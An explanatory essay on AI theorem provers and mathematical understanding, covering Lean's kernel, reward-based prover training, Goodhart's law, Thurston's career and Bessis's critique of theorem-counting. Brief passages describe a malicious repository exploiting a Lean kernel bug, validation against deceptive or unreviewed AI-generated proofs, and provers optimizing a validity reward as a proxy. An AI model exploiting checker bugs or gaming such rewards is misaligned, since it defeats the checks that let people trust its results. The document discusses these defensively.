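# Theorem Production and Mathematical Understanding: What AI Provers Show About the Difference

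## Theorems, proofs and proof checkers

Mathematicians settle questions by proof, an argument which shows that a statement must hold, given other statements they already accept. Until recently, people found nearly all proofs. AI provers, artificial intelligence systems that search for proofs, now find them too. By April 2026, as the philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) noted in *Mathematical Understanding*, such systems were producing new results "with only modest user interaction". Mathematicians rank one another largely by the theorems they prove, yet many of them say that their purpose is understanding. As long as every hard theorem required a new idea from somebody, they seldom had to say whether they were rewarding the theorem or the understanding.

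An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof as a starting point, for example that every whole number has a next one. A definition fixes what a word means. A conjecture is a statement that somebody has proposed but nobody has proved, and it becomes a theorem once somebody proves it. A lemma is a smaller theorem used as a step towards a larger one. *Proofs* (Granville, 2023) quotes the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson on the textbook view: "Theorems are deductions from axioms." Nathanson calls this belief naive, and in practice hardly anyone goes back to the axioms. A proof may start from any result that other mathematicians have already established.

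### One theorem, two proofs

Adding the first five odd numbers in order gives the running totals 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. These are the squares of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which suggests the conjecture that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Checking a million cases would not prove it, because the claim covers every n.

The usual proof is by induction, which involves showing that the claim holds for n = 1 and that whenever it holds for some number k, it also holds for k + 1. The first part is immediate, since 1 = 1². For the second, suppose that the first k odd numbers add up to k². The next odd number is 2k + 1, so the new total is k² + 2k + 1, which equals (k + 1)². Since the claim holds for 1, it therefore holds for 2, then for 3, and so on for every positive whole number.

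The other proof is a picture. Start with a single dot in a corner and keep wrapping an L-shaped border around it. In this drawing each digit marks the step at which its dot arrived:

```
5 5 5 5 5
4 4 4 4 5
3 3 3 4 5
2 2 3 4 5
1 2 3 4 5
```

To enlarge a square with k dots on a side, one adds k dots along the top, k down the right-hand edge and one in the corner. That makes 2k + 1 dots, which is the next odd number. Starting from a single dot, the first four borders add 3, 5, 7 and 9 dots, so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 fills a five-by-five square. The same construction works at every size.

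Both arguments establish the fact. A strict reader may even say that they are the same argument, since the drawing shows only the case n = 5 and convinces us of the rest only if we notice that the border always has 2k + 1 dots, which is the algebra of the induction step. But somebody has to guess n² before induction can confirm it, whereas the picture produces the square in front of us. The picture also suggests what to try next. If we wrap layers around a cube instead, the layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 small cubes, which add up to 64, or 4³. A person who had only checked the induction line by line could find that too, but nothing in the checking would prompt it. The demand for more than truth goes back at least to Aristotle, who, in a passage that Granville quotes, wanted the premises of a demonstration to be "explanatory of the conclusion" as well as true.

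### Formal proofs and the Lean kernel

Both of these are informal proofs. They use ordinary language, and in one case a drawing, and they rely on a trained reader to fill the gaps. A formal proof has no gaps: its author writes every step in a precise language, so that a program can check it. People write and check formal proofs in software known as a proof assistant, and the one that matters most here is Lean. In Lean, the theorem about odd numbers can look like this:

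```
theorem sum_odds (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The first two lines are the statement. `Finset.range n` stands for the numbers from 0 to n − 1, so 2i + 1 runs through the first n odd numbers. The remaining lines are the proof, with one line for the starting case (here n = 0) and one for the step from k to k + 1. The word `ring` calls a small program that does the school algebra.

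Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Its users share Mathlib, a human-curated library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on. At a workshop in June 2025, 57 early-career researchers worked on formalizing results that included the prime number theorem, a classical result on how primes thin out among large numbers. Anyone can reuse the lemmas they coded.

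Lean checks proofs in two layers. Commands such as `ring`, which Lean users call tactics, may search for a proof by any method. They must then write out what they find as a proof term, a complete record of the derivation in Lean's core language. A small program, the kernel, reads this term and tests each step against the rules of the logic. If a bug makes a tactic produce an invalid term, the kernel rejects it. Users therefore need to trust only the kernel, a design that the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* traces to the "de Bruijn criterion" for proof assistants. In *Lean*, notes from a course at MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) see this design as a natural fit with AI. The kernel applies the same test whether a professor, a student or a language model supplied the term.

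Small programs can still have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar discovered that Lean's kernel skipped a check on certain unusual definitions, which let a malicious program make it accept a proof of anything. The bug was in the code, not the underlying logic, and the developers fixed it in *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026). Somebody had built a repository around the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The repository passed the official kernel. It also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of a second, unrelated bug, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*.

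The developers' remedy is to have many kernels. They argue in Lean's own slides (2026) that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that no kernel would catch alone. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another. The official checker took about 34 minutes of computing time to recheck Mathlib and the fastest took 63 seconds, both far faster than anyone could referee the same material by hand. A false theorem could still slip through, but the risk is small, and it shrinks when several independent checkers agree.

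### What the check leaves open

An accepted proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses. Users can ask Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on. Three are standard. An unfamiliar axiom is a warning sign, as is the entry that appears when part of the proof is missing and marked with the placeholder `sorry`. *Validating a Lean Proof*, the developers' guide in the Lean Language Reference, describes stricter procedures for proofs that may have been written to deceive, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. In the strictest procedure, the user writes the statement in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

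Even then, somebody has to make sure that the formal statement expresses what people meant. In Lean's whole numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. The statement "some whole number n satisfies n − 1 = n" is false in ordinary arithmetic, but it can be proved in Lean by taking n = 0. A misplaced condition in a definition can likewise make the formal version of a famous conjecture trivial. The risk grows with autoformalization, in which an AI system translates informal mathematics into formal code. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *From Solvers to Research* that a translation can compile, and even have a proof, while changing the meaning of the original. The kernel can't detect such a change because it checks the proof only against the formal statement.

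A proof can also pass the checker and still be unreadable. The philosopher Danielle Macbeth (2012), in *Proof and Understanding in Mathematical Practice*, described fully formalized proofs as "usually unintelligible". Length is one reason, but short formal proofs can be just as opaque. Lean's home page displays Euler's four-square identity, which shows that the product of two sums of four squares is again a sum of four squares. The entire proof is the word `grind`, the name of an automatic procedure. Lean accepts this proof, but it doesn't explain to the reader why the identity holds.

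The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that journals judge whether each paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean has no bearing on the second question. Lean will certify even a trivial statement, such as that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### Training on the checker's verdict

The kernel saves anyone building an AI prover the expense of having people grade proofs. Language models learn to reason partly through reinforcement learning, in which the system makes many attempts and an automatic score, the reward, strengthens whatever led to the good ones. In most subjects somebody has to grade the attempts, but in formal mathematics the proof assistant does it. Avigad says the proof assistant was valuable to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover and the first to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, because it let the system explore and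 learn without human judgment.

The model receives a proof state, which lists the open goals and available facts, and proposes a tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns either a new state or an error message. The cycle repeats until no goals remain or the budget runs out. The simplest reward is 1 if the checker accepts the finished proof and 0 if it does not. Jiang and colleagues describe several provers that learn from proof-assistant outcomes, including DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and a related method called expert iteration, in which the proofs that pass become training examples for the next round. A newer variant scores single steps, using Lean to label valid tactics and locate the earliest failure.

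All these scores measure validity. If one prover finds the five-line induction above and another proves the same theorem through four thousand lines of correct detours, both receive a pass-or-fail reward of 1. A lemma that would help a human reader adds nothing to the reward unless it also helps the prover finish.

Such training may still produce readable proofs. Search budgets favour shorter proofs, and splitting a theorem into sensible subgoals makes it easier for the machine as well as the reader. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 trains on such decompositions. Many provers also start from language models trained on a great deal of human mathematics, and their proofs may keep some of its style. But any readability is a by-product, and researchers who want cleaner proofs have built separate tools, such as ImProver and ProofOptimizer, which simplify or reorganize a proof after the search.

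### Two accounts of understanding

If a checked proof can leave everyone in the dark, it would help to know what is missing. Avigad begins with a theorem that mathematicians prove in more than one way: if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². One proof multiplies everything out and regroups the terms:

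(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone with school algebra can verify this, but it doesn't explain why the result is true. The second proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. It takes a line or two to show that the norm of a product is the product of the norms, and the theorem follows. For example, 5 is the norm of 2 + i and 13 is the norm of 3 + 2i, and (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, whose norm is 16 + 49 = 65. Replacing 3 + 2i with 3 − 2i, which has the same norm, gives the product 8 − i, whose norm is 64 + 1 = 65. The second proof therefore explains both ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares, and it introduces a number system that number theorists use constantly.

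Avigad proposes that understanding consists of abilities. Understanding a proof means being able to justify each step and also to discover the proof and others like it. He quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want to know why the steps of a demonstration "are linked together in one order rather than in another". The account fits how people talk. A teacher asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will list problems the student can solve and theorems the student can apply. The account also explains how mathematics can progress without a new theorem. When Bernhard Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers, he gave his successors the means they used to prove the prime number theorem in 1896.

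One may object that a person could acquire all the right abilities by drill and still miss the moment when the mathematics becomes clear. Avigad treats that moment as evidence of something to explain, but he holds that a theory of understanding needs only a good enough description of the abilities. He also allows that these abilities may belong to a student, a research community or a neural network. On this account, an AI prover that can prove a theorem and related ones already has some of the understanding, even if no human does. Whether anyone has understood a theorem therefore depends on which person or system we mean and what they can do with it.

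In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, the logician Yehuda Rav (1999) called ordinary proofs "the locus of mathematical knowledge" and said their content goes well beyond the theorems that summarize them. A zbMATH review of the paper describes theorems as "mainly tags" for finding one's way among the proofs. Rav asked readers to imagine a machine called PYTHIAGORA that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. As Enayat (2026) retells the story in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, if mathematicians wanted only truth, they could then stop proving things, but they would lose the methods, distinctions and links between fields that they learn through proving.

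AI provers complicate Rav's thought experiment because they supply a proof along with the answer. That alone would not have satisfied Rav, who distinguished ordinary proofs from formal derivations and disputed the common view that every mainstream informal proof has a counterpart in a first-order formal system, the standard kind in logic. Mathematicians may be able to take methods from a machine's proof, and Enayat, a logician, expects that they will learn from some of these methods. But he thinks it more likely that certified proofs will accumulate faster than anyone can absorb them. Avigad's chapter opens with William Thurston's remark that the measure of success is whether people understand mathematics better, and Thurston would have considered such an accumulation a poor result.

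### Goodhart's law

A proxy is something measurable that people use in place of what they care about. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems are rewarded for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities broke down when the authorities tried to steer by them. Exam scores, for example, are a fair guide to what pupils have learned until teachers begin to drill the exam. The strength of the effect depends on how easily someone can raise the measure without serving the goal. It used to be hard to raise a theorem count this way, because a difficult proof usually required a person to see something new. A prover that learns from whether the kernel accepts its proofs can raise the count with any valid proof. Kernel bugs and mistranslated statements aside, the kernel's results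 stay accurate under that pressure, but it becomes unsafe to infer that somebody knows why a theorem is true from the fact that it has a proof.

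## William Thurston's two fields

The American geometer William Thurston (1946–2012) saw in his own career that proving theorems does not always spread understanding. In the early 1970s he proved theorems in one field so quickly that other mathematicians left it. In the next field he held theorems back and spent the time teaching people how he thought, and more mathematicians joined. He told both stories in his essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). His case shows that new theorems can outpace understanding even when a human proves them and writes for other people.

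### Foliations

A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space close up, as the Earth's surface looks flat to somebody standing on it. A foliation fills a manifold with layers, called leaves, that lie side by side like the pages of a closed book. Thurston once defined a foliation as "a manifold made out of a striped fabric", with infinitely thin stripes. In *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), François Laudenbach and Athanase Papadopoulos think this conveys the meaning better than any formal definition.

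Stripes can cover a doughnut completely if they run as parallel rings around the tube. On a globe, the circles of latitude shrink to a point at each pole, and any other pattern of stripes also breaks down somewhere. Topologists, who study the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending, detect the difference with a number called the Euler characteristic. To find it, divide the surface into polygons and take the number of corners, minus edges, plus faces. A cube, which to a topologist is a sphere, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A three-by-three grid of squares, with its opposite sides glued together to make a doughnut, gives 9 − 18 + 9 = 0. A similar count gives the Euler characteristic in higher dimensions. A closed manifold, meaning one of finite size with no edge, can have a foliation by leaves one dimension smaller than itself only if its Euler characteristic is 0.

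Thurston proved the converse in 1976, that every closed manifold with Euler characteristic 0 has such a foliation. Before that, topologists had only particular examples, starting with the one Georges Reeb found on the three-dimensional sphere in the 1940s. Earlier, in 1971, Claude Godbillon and Jacques Vey had found a way to assign a number to certain foliations, but at first nobody knew whether it could be nonzero. Thurston, still a graduate student, soon showed that it can take every real value. According to Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, he solved all the major open problems about foliations in four or five years.

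Within a couple of years people began to leave the field. Thurston heard that mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. He denied that the subject had run out of questions and gave two other reasons. First, he wrote up conclusions he had reached after long reflection and assumed a background that few readers shared. He also included cryptic hints that mystified most people, such as the remark that the Godbillon–Vey number measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. Second, he had left newcomers little to gain. He had assumed that they wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand things for themselves, and they needed theorems of their own because the profession rewards what he called "theorem-credits".

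Other people's recollections support the first reason. *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020) quotes the topologist André Haefliger, who remembered that when a referee asked for more explanation in Thurston's thesis, Thurston, "busy proving more theorems", decided not to publish it. Valentin Poénaru worked at Orsay, which had a strong foliation group. In a memoir printed by Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, he says several mathematicians tried to explain the 1976 theorem there but got bogged down before they reached the main point.

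Part of the difficulty was avoidable. Thurston's proof, the central proof in the field, used a deep theorem by John Mather, though he wrote only that one step "currently" seemed to need background of this kind. According to Gaël Meigniez, in *Regularization and minimization of Haefliger structures of codimension one* (2009), mathematicians came to believe that Mather's theorem was indispensable. More than thirty years after Thurston's proof, Meigniez managed without it in dimensions four and above, and Laudenbach and Meigniez (2011), in *Haefliger's codimension-one singular foliations, open books and twisted open books*, gave a very simple proof in dimension three. Meigniez also proved a new theorem, that in dimensions four and above every connected closed manifold with Euler characteristic 0 has a foliation in which each leaf passes arbitrarily close to every point.

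A rival explanation is that Thurston had finished the subject. *William P. Thurston, 1946-2012* (2012), an obituary notice from the Tehran research institute IPM, says the area "seemed to be finished" because he had answered most of the important questions. Yet specialists still had problems to work on. Steven Hurder, surveying the field's problem lists, counts two from 1976 alone, and a group in Lille later proved new theorems about the Godbillon–Vey number. But a graduate student also needs other people to care about the answer, and they may stop caring once the famous problems are solved. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) treats Thurston's story as an example of how the choice of a problem depends on a "contact of minds" with an audience.

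Mathematical fashion had also changed. In 1976–77 the Orsay topologists were already running a seminar on Thurston's new work on surfaces, so some of those who left foliations were following him to his new subject. Thurston doesn't say how many people left or when, and his account is not enough to separate these causes.

### Three-dimensional spaces

Every closed surface can carry a uniform geometry. A sphere has a round one. A doughnut can have a flat one, as in a video game where a ship that leaves the right edge of the screen returns on the left. A surface with more holes has a hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. In the mid-1970s Thurston conjectured that, similarly, every three-dimensional manifold can be cut in a standard way into pieces that each carry one of eight geometries. This geometrization conjecture implies the Poincaré conjecture,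 that a closed three-dimensional space must be a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Two or three years later Thurston proved geometrization for Haken manifolds, a large class that can be cut into simpler pieces along suitable surfaces.

Few topologists then knew any hyperbolic geometry. A distinguished colleague told Poénaru that it was just "a gadget". Thurston wrote that he changed his approach partly in reaction to what had happened with foliations. His friend Dennis Sullivan, also writing in Laudenbach and Papadopoulos's collection, confirms that Thurston put off writing a definitive text because he did not want to see another field "tsunamied".

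Thurston taught a course and mailed out the notes in instalments, to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers typically replied that the notes were inspiring and that their seminar had just spent three weeks on the details of one section. At a workshop at Bowdoin in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain some parts of his proof to the topologists in two minutes, while the analysts needed an hour. For other parts the reverse was true, and for many parts nobody present had the background. He called this missing background "infrastructure". He concentrated on building it and was slow to publish theorems he already knew how to prove.

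Thurston thought he had earned less credit this way than he could have. When he did write papers giving the substantive parts of the Haken proof, he got almost no feedback. He regretted not having published more, and he became "somewhat disengaged" as the subject moved on. But other people had room to find their own proofs, and many mathematicians learned to use ideas that had once been only in his head. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos name six doctoral theses from the 1980s that drew on his notes, on courses at Orsay, or on the Orsay seminar's book. Progress could still be slow. The seminar was stuck on one step until Thurston gave a hint in an intense half-hour in 1978. Michel Boileau heard him lecture on a related theorem in 1984 but understood the ideas only thirteen years later, when he began to write out a complete proof with two colleagues.

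Thurston expected his own proof to have only "temporary logical value" because a general proof would replace it. Grigori Perelman found the general proof in 2002 by a different method, and Thurston said he could not have found it himself. When he accepted a prize in 2012, Thurston was pleased that "many people have proven theorems that I once tried and failed to prove".

Thurston published differently in the two fields and got opposite results. His explanation is plausible, and the recollections from Orsay fit it, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how he published, because the fields also differed in what he left to prove. He had settled the main conjecture in foliations, while the one he posed in three dimensions stayed open for about 25 years and contained the most famous problem in topology. That conjecture would have drawn people in however he wrote.

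### Jaffe and Quinn's complaint

Thurston wrote the essay because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used geometrization as a cautionary tale in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993). They were worried about the influence of string theorists, who were bringing striking but unproved claims into geometry. In physics, theorists speculate and experimenters check. Jaffe and Quinn thought mathematics could tolerate a similar division between speculation and proof if authors labelled their work honestly. They wanted speculative papers to use the word "conjecture" instead of "theorem", and they wanted a major share of the credit for the final result to go to whoever proved it.

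Their main reason was what they called the "dead area" problem. Mathematicians do not give credit twice for the same result, so if a famous person claims a theorem without a full proof, anyone who supplies the missing details earns very little. Rigorous mathematicians therefore avoid the area, and nobody can safely build on the claimed results. Jaffe and Quinn blamed this problem for the slow start of topology after Henri Poincaré's brilliant but sketchy paper of 1895. They gave Thurston's theorem on Haken manifolds as another example. He had never fully published the proof, they wrote, and for many researchers the theorem became "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

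This resembles Thurston's own account of foliations, in which people abandon a field because one person has already taken the credit. But Thurston had published proofs of his most important theorems about foliations, so labeling results honestly would not have kept people in the field.

### Thurston's question

Thurston thought that Jaffe and Quinn had started from the wrong question. Asking "How do mathematicians prove theorems?" means assuming that there is a uniform, settled practice of proof and that progress consists of proving theorems. He preferred to ask "How do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?" Nobody, he wrote, was trying to meet an "abstract production quota" of definitions, theorems and proofs. He compared the mistake to that of a beginner who prints out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then finds that the list was not what he wanted. He thought the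 controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem also reflected a wish for understanding, and that most of the people involved did not doubt the result.

His main example is the derivative, which measures how fast a function changes. The derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6. A student may know this from the symbolic rule that turns x² into 2x. It is also the slope of the line that touches the curve at that point. If x² is the distance in metres that a car has covered after x seconds, 6 is its speed in metres per second after three seconds. The derivative also gives an approximation, since 3.01² is very nearly 9 + 6 × 0.01. Under a strong enough microscope, the curve near that point looks like a straight line of slope 6. Thurston lists these five interpretations and two more, one using infinitely small quantities and one using the strict logical language of limits. He then skips to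 an invented 37th entry, which involves a "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle", to show that the list never has to end.

Thurston remembered learning each of these ways of thinking about the derivative as something new and working to reconcile it with the others. He wrote that the differences "start to evaporate" when mathematicians translate the ideas into precise definitions. The strict definition is enough for checking a proof, but a person who knows only that will miss uses of the derivative that the other ways of thinking make obvious.

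Thurston objected to how mathematicians were rewarded. They depend on ideas they pick up from one another, so he compared them to a soccer team, which nobody would judge by counting each player's goals. Even if one person could prove every theorem within reach, he wrote, the theorems "are wasted if nobody else learns them". David Bessis later based his argument that theorems were only a proxy on a similar idea. Thurston did not want lower standards of proof, however. He even predicted programs that would help people assemble large bodies of formally correct mathematics, though in 1994 he considered formal proofs "mostly irrelevant" to daily practice.

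### The replies

Several well-known mathematicians published replies to Jaffe and Quinn alongside Thurston's. Michael Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), agreed that authors should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but he feared that the proposal would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age". He argued that new ideas are often dubious at first. He also disputed the rule about credit, citing W. V. D. Hodge, whose own proof of his theory of harmonic forms was faulty. Better analysts repaired the proof, but mathematicians still honour Hodge for the idea.

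Armand Borel rejected the proposed division outright, but he gave Jaffe and Quinn some support on Thurston. He wrote that no part of mathematics can flourish for long without solid foundations and proofs. Their absence had harmed Italian algebraic geometry, and he felt that this was "probably so for the Thurston program, too". Jeremy Gray, a historian, added that the harm extends beyond students and young researchers to everyone who works away from the main research centres, because they too may rely on insecure claims without knowing how far the experts discount them. Thurston could answer that people in his field quickly accepted and used the Haken theorem, but they did so partly on the word of experts he had talked to at length. Gray was worried about mathematicians without that kind of access.

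Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), replied that Thurston was describing the level of understanding a teacher might want to instil in students, which they thought was enough for appreciation but usually not for research. Thurston had cited Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to show that experts can accept an argument from its main ideas long before anybody checks the details. Jaffe and Quinn pointed out that in December 1993 the details were still inconclusive. The experts were right about the approach, but a close reading of the manuscript exposed a gap in the proof, which Wiles closed with Richard Taylor's help in 1994.

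As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, Thurston was also defending his own work, which people who quote the essay often forget. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston says?*, object to using the essay as evidence of how mathematicians in general work, and contrast it with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians whose practice looks very different. Jaffe and Quinn warned him against generalizing from his own "extraordinary power".

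His views changed little afterwards. In October 2010 somebody asked on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, how an ordinary mathematician can contribute to the subject. *Thurston's Paean* reproduces his answer, that one should think about contributing to humanity by pursuing mathematics. He added that it is "really secondary" who first sets foot on some square metre of land. By his own account, though, he had long been in a position where he did not need to compete for credit, unlike the graduate students who avoided foliations in the 1970s.

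## David Bessis's argument that theorems were only a proxy

Thurston criticized the system of theorem-credits while holding one of its highest awards, the Fields Medal. David Bessis, a French mathematician, took up the criticism from outside the profession, having left research more than fifteen years earlier and founded a machine-learning company. In his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, he argues that mathematicians rewarded hard theorems because these were good evidence of new concepts that help people think, which mathematicians valued more than the theorems but could not measure. In his view, AI provers have made that evidence unreliable.

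Bessis begins with his own career. He never wrote up the theorem he considers his best. It came to him in Lausanne while he was preparing his last invited conference talk, and he added it as a remark at the bottom of the final slide. He was too busy with his company to write a proof and hoped that some younger mathematician would do it. He now calls this stupid, because claiming the result removed anyone else's reason to write it up. This is a small example of the dead areas that Jaffe and Quinn described.

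### Two definitions and a conjecture

The result he ranks second grew out of the study of braids. With three strings hanging side by side, A means crossing the two on the left and B means crossing the two on the right, with the left string of the pair always passing in front. ABA and BAB both reverse the order of the strings, and one can slide either braid into the other without cutting anything. This braid is called the half-twist. Building on a 1969 paper by F. A. Garside, mathematicians can write any braid in a standard form made from pieces of the half-twist, and so decide whether two descriptions give the same braid. They later found the same pattern in other groups, which are collections of moves that one can combine and undo. In these "Garside groups", an element called the Garside element plays the role of the half-twist.

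Repeating AB three times gives ABABAB, which is ABA followed by BAB. That makes two half-twists, or one full turn of all the strings, so AB is a third of a full turn. Mathematicians call such elements periodic, and Bessis wanted to know whether every periodic element could serve as the Garside element of some Garside structure. If it could, they could easily work out which other elements commute with it. In *Garside categories, periodic loops and cyclic sets* (2006), he answered "Almost!", and he thought the question was posed in the wrong mathematical language.

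A group is like a railway with a single station, where every journey is a round trip. A category can have many stations, and two journeys combine only if the second starts where the first ends. Bessis made new stations by cutting up the half-twist. With three strings there are six ways to split it into a first and a second part, if either part may be empty:

```
(nothing) · ABA      A · BA      AB · A
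ABA · (nothing)      B · AB      BA · B
```

Each splitting becomes a station. A move from one station to the next takes the first part, swaps the letters A and B in it, and puts it at the end. This turns A · BA into BA · B, and a second move gives B · AB, which is the original splitting with A and B swapped throughout. The old railway already had the symmetry that swaps A and B, and the new one has a kind of square root of it, a symmetry that gives the swap when applied twice. Splitting the half-twist into m parts gives an m-th root. These finer symmetries let Bessis prove his Theorem 0.5, which says that in a suitably divided category, a periodic element becomes a Garside element, up to a change of starting point.

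Once Bessis had the definitions, the proof took only a few pages. He recalls that the hard part was sensing that something like Theorem 0.5 should be true and finding a setting in which it was easy to express. He is proudest of two definitions, that of a Garside structure on a category and another that contains the core idea of dividing it. He never submitted the preprint, which carries the warning "First draft, some details and proofs are missing". Other mathematicians have cited it dozens of times, and a 700-page book on Garside theory supplied much of what he had left out.

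His reputation came from a different paper, in which he proved the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. These are groups of symmetries generated by mirror-like reflections in a space with complex coordinates. The conjecture is that removing all the mirrors leaves a K(π,1) space. In the simplest case, the space is the plane of complex numbers and the only mirror is the point 0, so removing it leaves a plane with a hole. A loop can wind round the hole any number of times. If we unroll the plane so that each turn leads to a new level, like the ramp in a multi-storey car park, we get a surface that can shrink to a point. A space that unrolls in this way is a K(π,1), where π stands for its group of loops. Three-dimensional space with a point missing is not one, because a balloon around the missing point cannot shrink to a point, although every loop can. According to *Hyperpolygonal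 arrangements* (2025), the group of loops in a K(π,1) space determines its cohomology, a standard algebraic record of its holes. Most ways of placing the mirrors do not give such a space.

Egbert Brieskorn conjectured in 1971 that removing the mirrors of a finite real reflection group from complex space always leaves a K(π,1) space, and Pierre Deligne soon proved it. For complex groups, six exceptional cases remained open until Bessis settled them in *Finite complex reflection arrangements are K(π,1)*, a 2006 preprint that he revised in 2013. He now calls the definition of divided categories the "magic ingredient" of the proof. He writes that the David who solved the conjecture is "a social parasite" of the much better mathematician who wrote the definitions.

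In the two papers, however, only the last of the six cases needs divided categories. The other five follow from a theorem that relies on different new ideas, including a way of representing braids by paths that Bessis named tunnels. In the preprint, Bessis presents his definition of a Garside category as a simple variant of one by Daan Krammer, and says that François Digne and Jean Michel had independently studied a related notion. These details support his view that the conjecture required new concepts, but they also suggest that credit for concepts would be as hard to divide as credit for theorems.

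A new concept did not immediately bring understanding to others, either. None of the referees could get through the original section on the last case, where the divided categories appear. More than five years passed between submission and the start of the revision, and for much of that time two letters from Deligne were the only sign Bessis had that anybody believed the proof. Documents that predate AI provers record all this, but only Bessis can say which part of the work was hard.

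### The honor code

Bessis distinguishes "official" from "secret" mathematics. Official mathematics consists of axioms, deductions and theorems, the part that a proof assistant can check. Secret mathematics happens in people's heads and includes the mental pictures and half-formed guesses that lead them to theorems and let them understand the results. He claims that mathematicians discuss it in private but follow an "honor code" in public. Under this code, definitions earn "zero points", exposition counts against its author, and the best jobs go to the people who proved the hardest theorems.

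Bessis quotes the British number theorist G. H. Hardy, who wrote that exposition, criticism and appreciation are "work for second-rate minds". He contrasts this with a quote from Peter Scholze, a 2018 Fields medallist: "What I care most about are definitions." Scholze had a vague idea of certain geometric objects but could not really think about them until he found a name for them, diamonds. Finding the name took him several months or even a year, and writing down the right definition took another two or three years. He found this far harder than the proofs.

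Bessis credits the code with keeping the discipline "exceptionally healthy and meritocratic". A theorem is true or false whoever proved it, so counting theorems leaves less room for favouritism than asking senior mathematicians whose definitions they find illuminating.

A mathematics professor who commented on the essay had not noticed colleagues clinging to any such code, and thought people cared more about what somebody brings to their intellectual community. The professor acknowledged that not working on age-old conjectures might explain this. Bessis replied that communities may differ, but that many mathematicians who value teaching and exposition still defer to theorem-proving in certain situations, especially hiring.

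Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT lend Bessis some support in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026). They describe an "ownership culture" built around priority and publication records, and they want hiring committees to stop treating papers alone as decisive. Their account is independent of his, but it is still testimony from insiders. Settling the matter would require a study that compares people who got jobs with people who did not and measures how much theorems, definitions and expository work each counted, and Bessis cites none.

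Álvaro Gutiérrez, a doctoral student at Bristol, raises a different objection in *A critique of the mathematical economy* (2026). He finds the comparison of theorems with currency "limited", partly because no two results are interchangeable and mathematicians give them away. He argues that a definition gains value when others use it. If it helps to prove a difficult theorem in another paper, and people then cite that theorem, the definition gains some of the theorem's value. The Garside preprint fits this account quite well. But the definition gains this value late and through a theorem, which is little help to someone applying for a first job.

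### Hard theorems as evidence of concepts

Although mathematicians cared about concepts, Bessis argues, rewarding theorems worked for so long because solving a big conjecture was "a cryptographic proof" of a real conceptual innovation. In cryptography, people can show that they hold a secret key by producing something that anyone can check but that nobody could feasibly make without the key. Similarly, a hiring committee could recognize the innovation without understanding the new concept, as long as it knew that the solution was correct and that other able people had failed to find one.

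This inference depends on human limitations. Bessis argues that proving theorems is so difficult for our brains that people could make progress only by patiently building concepts and getting used to them. Giuseppe Longo had put the premise more strongly in *Science, Problem Solving and Bibliometrics* (2014), writing that any relevant, difficult problem "requires the construction of a new theoretical frame". This is doubtful as a universal law, since Bessis himself says that the last step in proving a conjecture is often noticing that the missing piece was already in the literature. He supports the weaker claim, that hard theorems usually brought new concepts, with well-known examples and the recollections of people like Scholze, but he offers no count.

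Bessis bases his claim that AI has broken the link mainly on the observations of another mathematician, Daniel Litt, who read AI answers to First Proof, a set of ten research questions released in February 2026. Litt noticed that human authors often develop useful new objects and terminology as they write, while the models "usually just plow ahead". Litt is a careful expert, but he read a small sample early in a year when the systems improved a great deal.

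A hypothetical example shows why the link matters. Suppose people prove 100 hard theorems, and 90 of them introduce a concept others can reuse. A machine then proves another 900, and 90 of those introduce one. The share of theorems that introduce a reusable concept falls from 90% to 18%.

| | Hard theorems | With a reusable concept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Machine | 900 | 90 | 10% |
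| Together | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |

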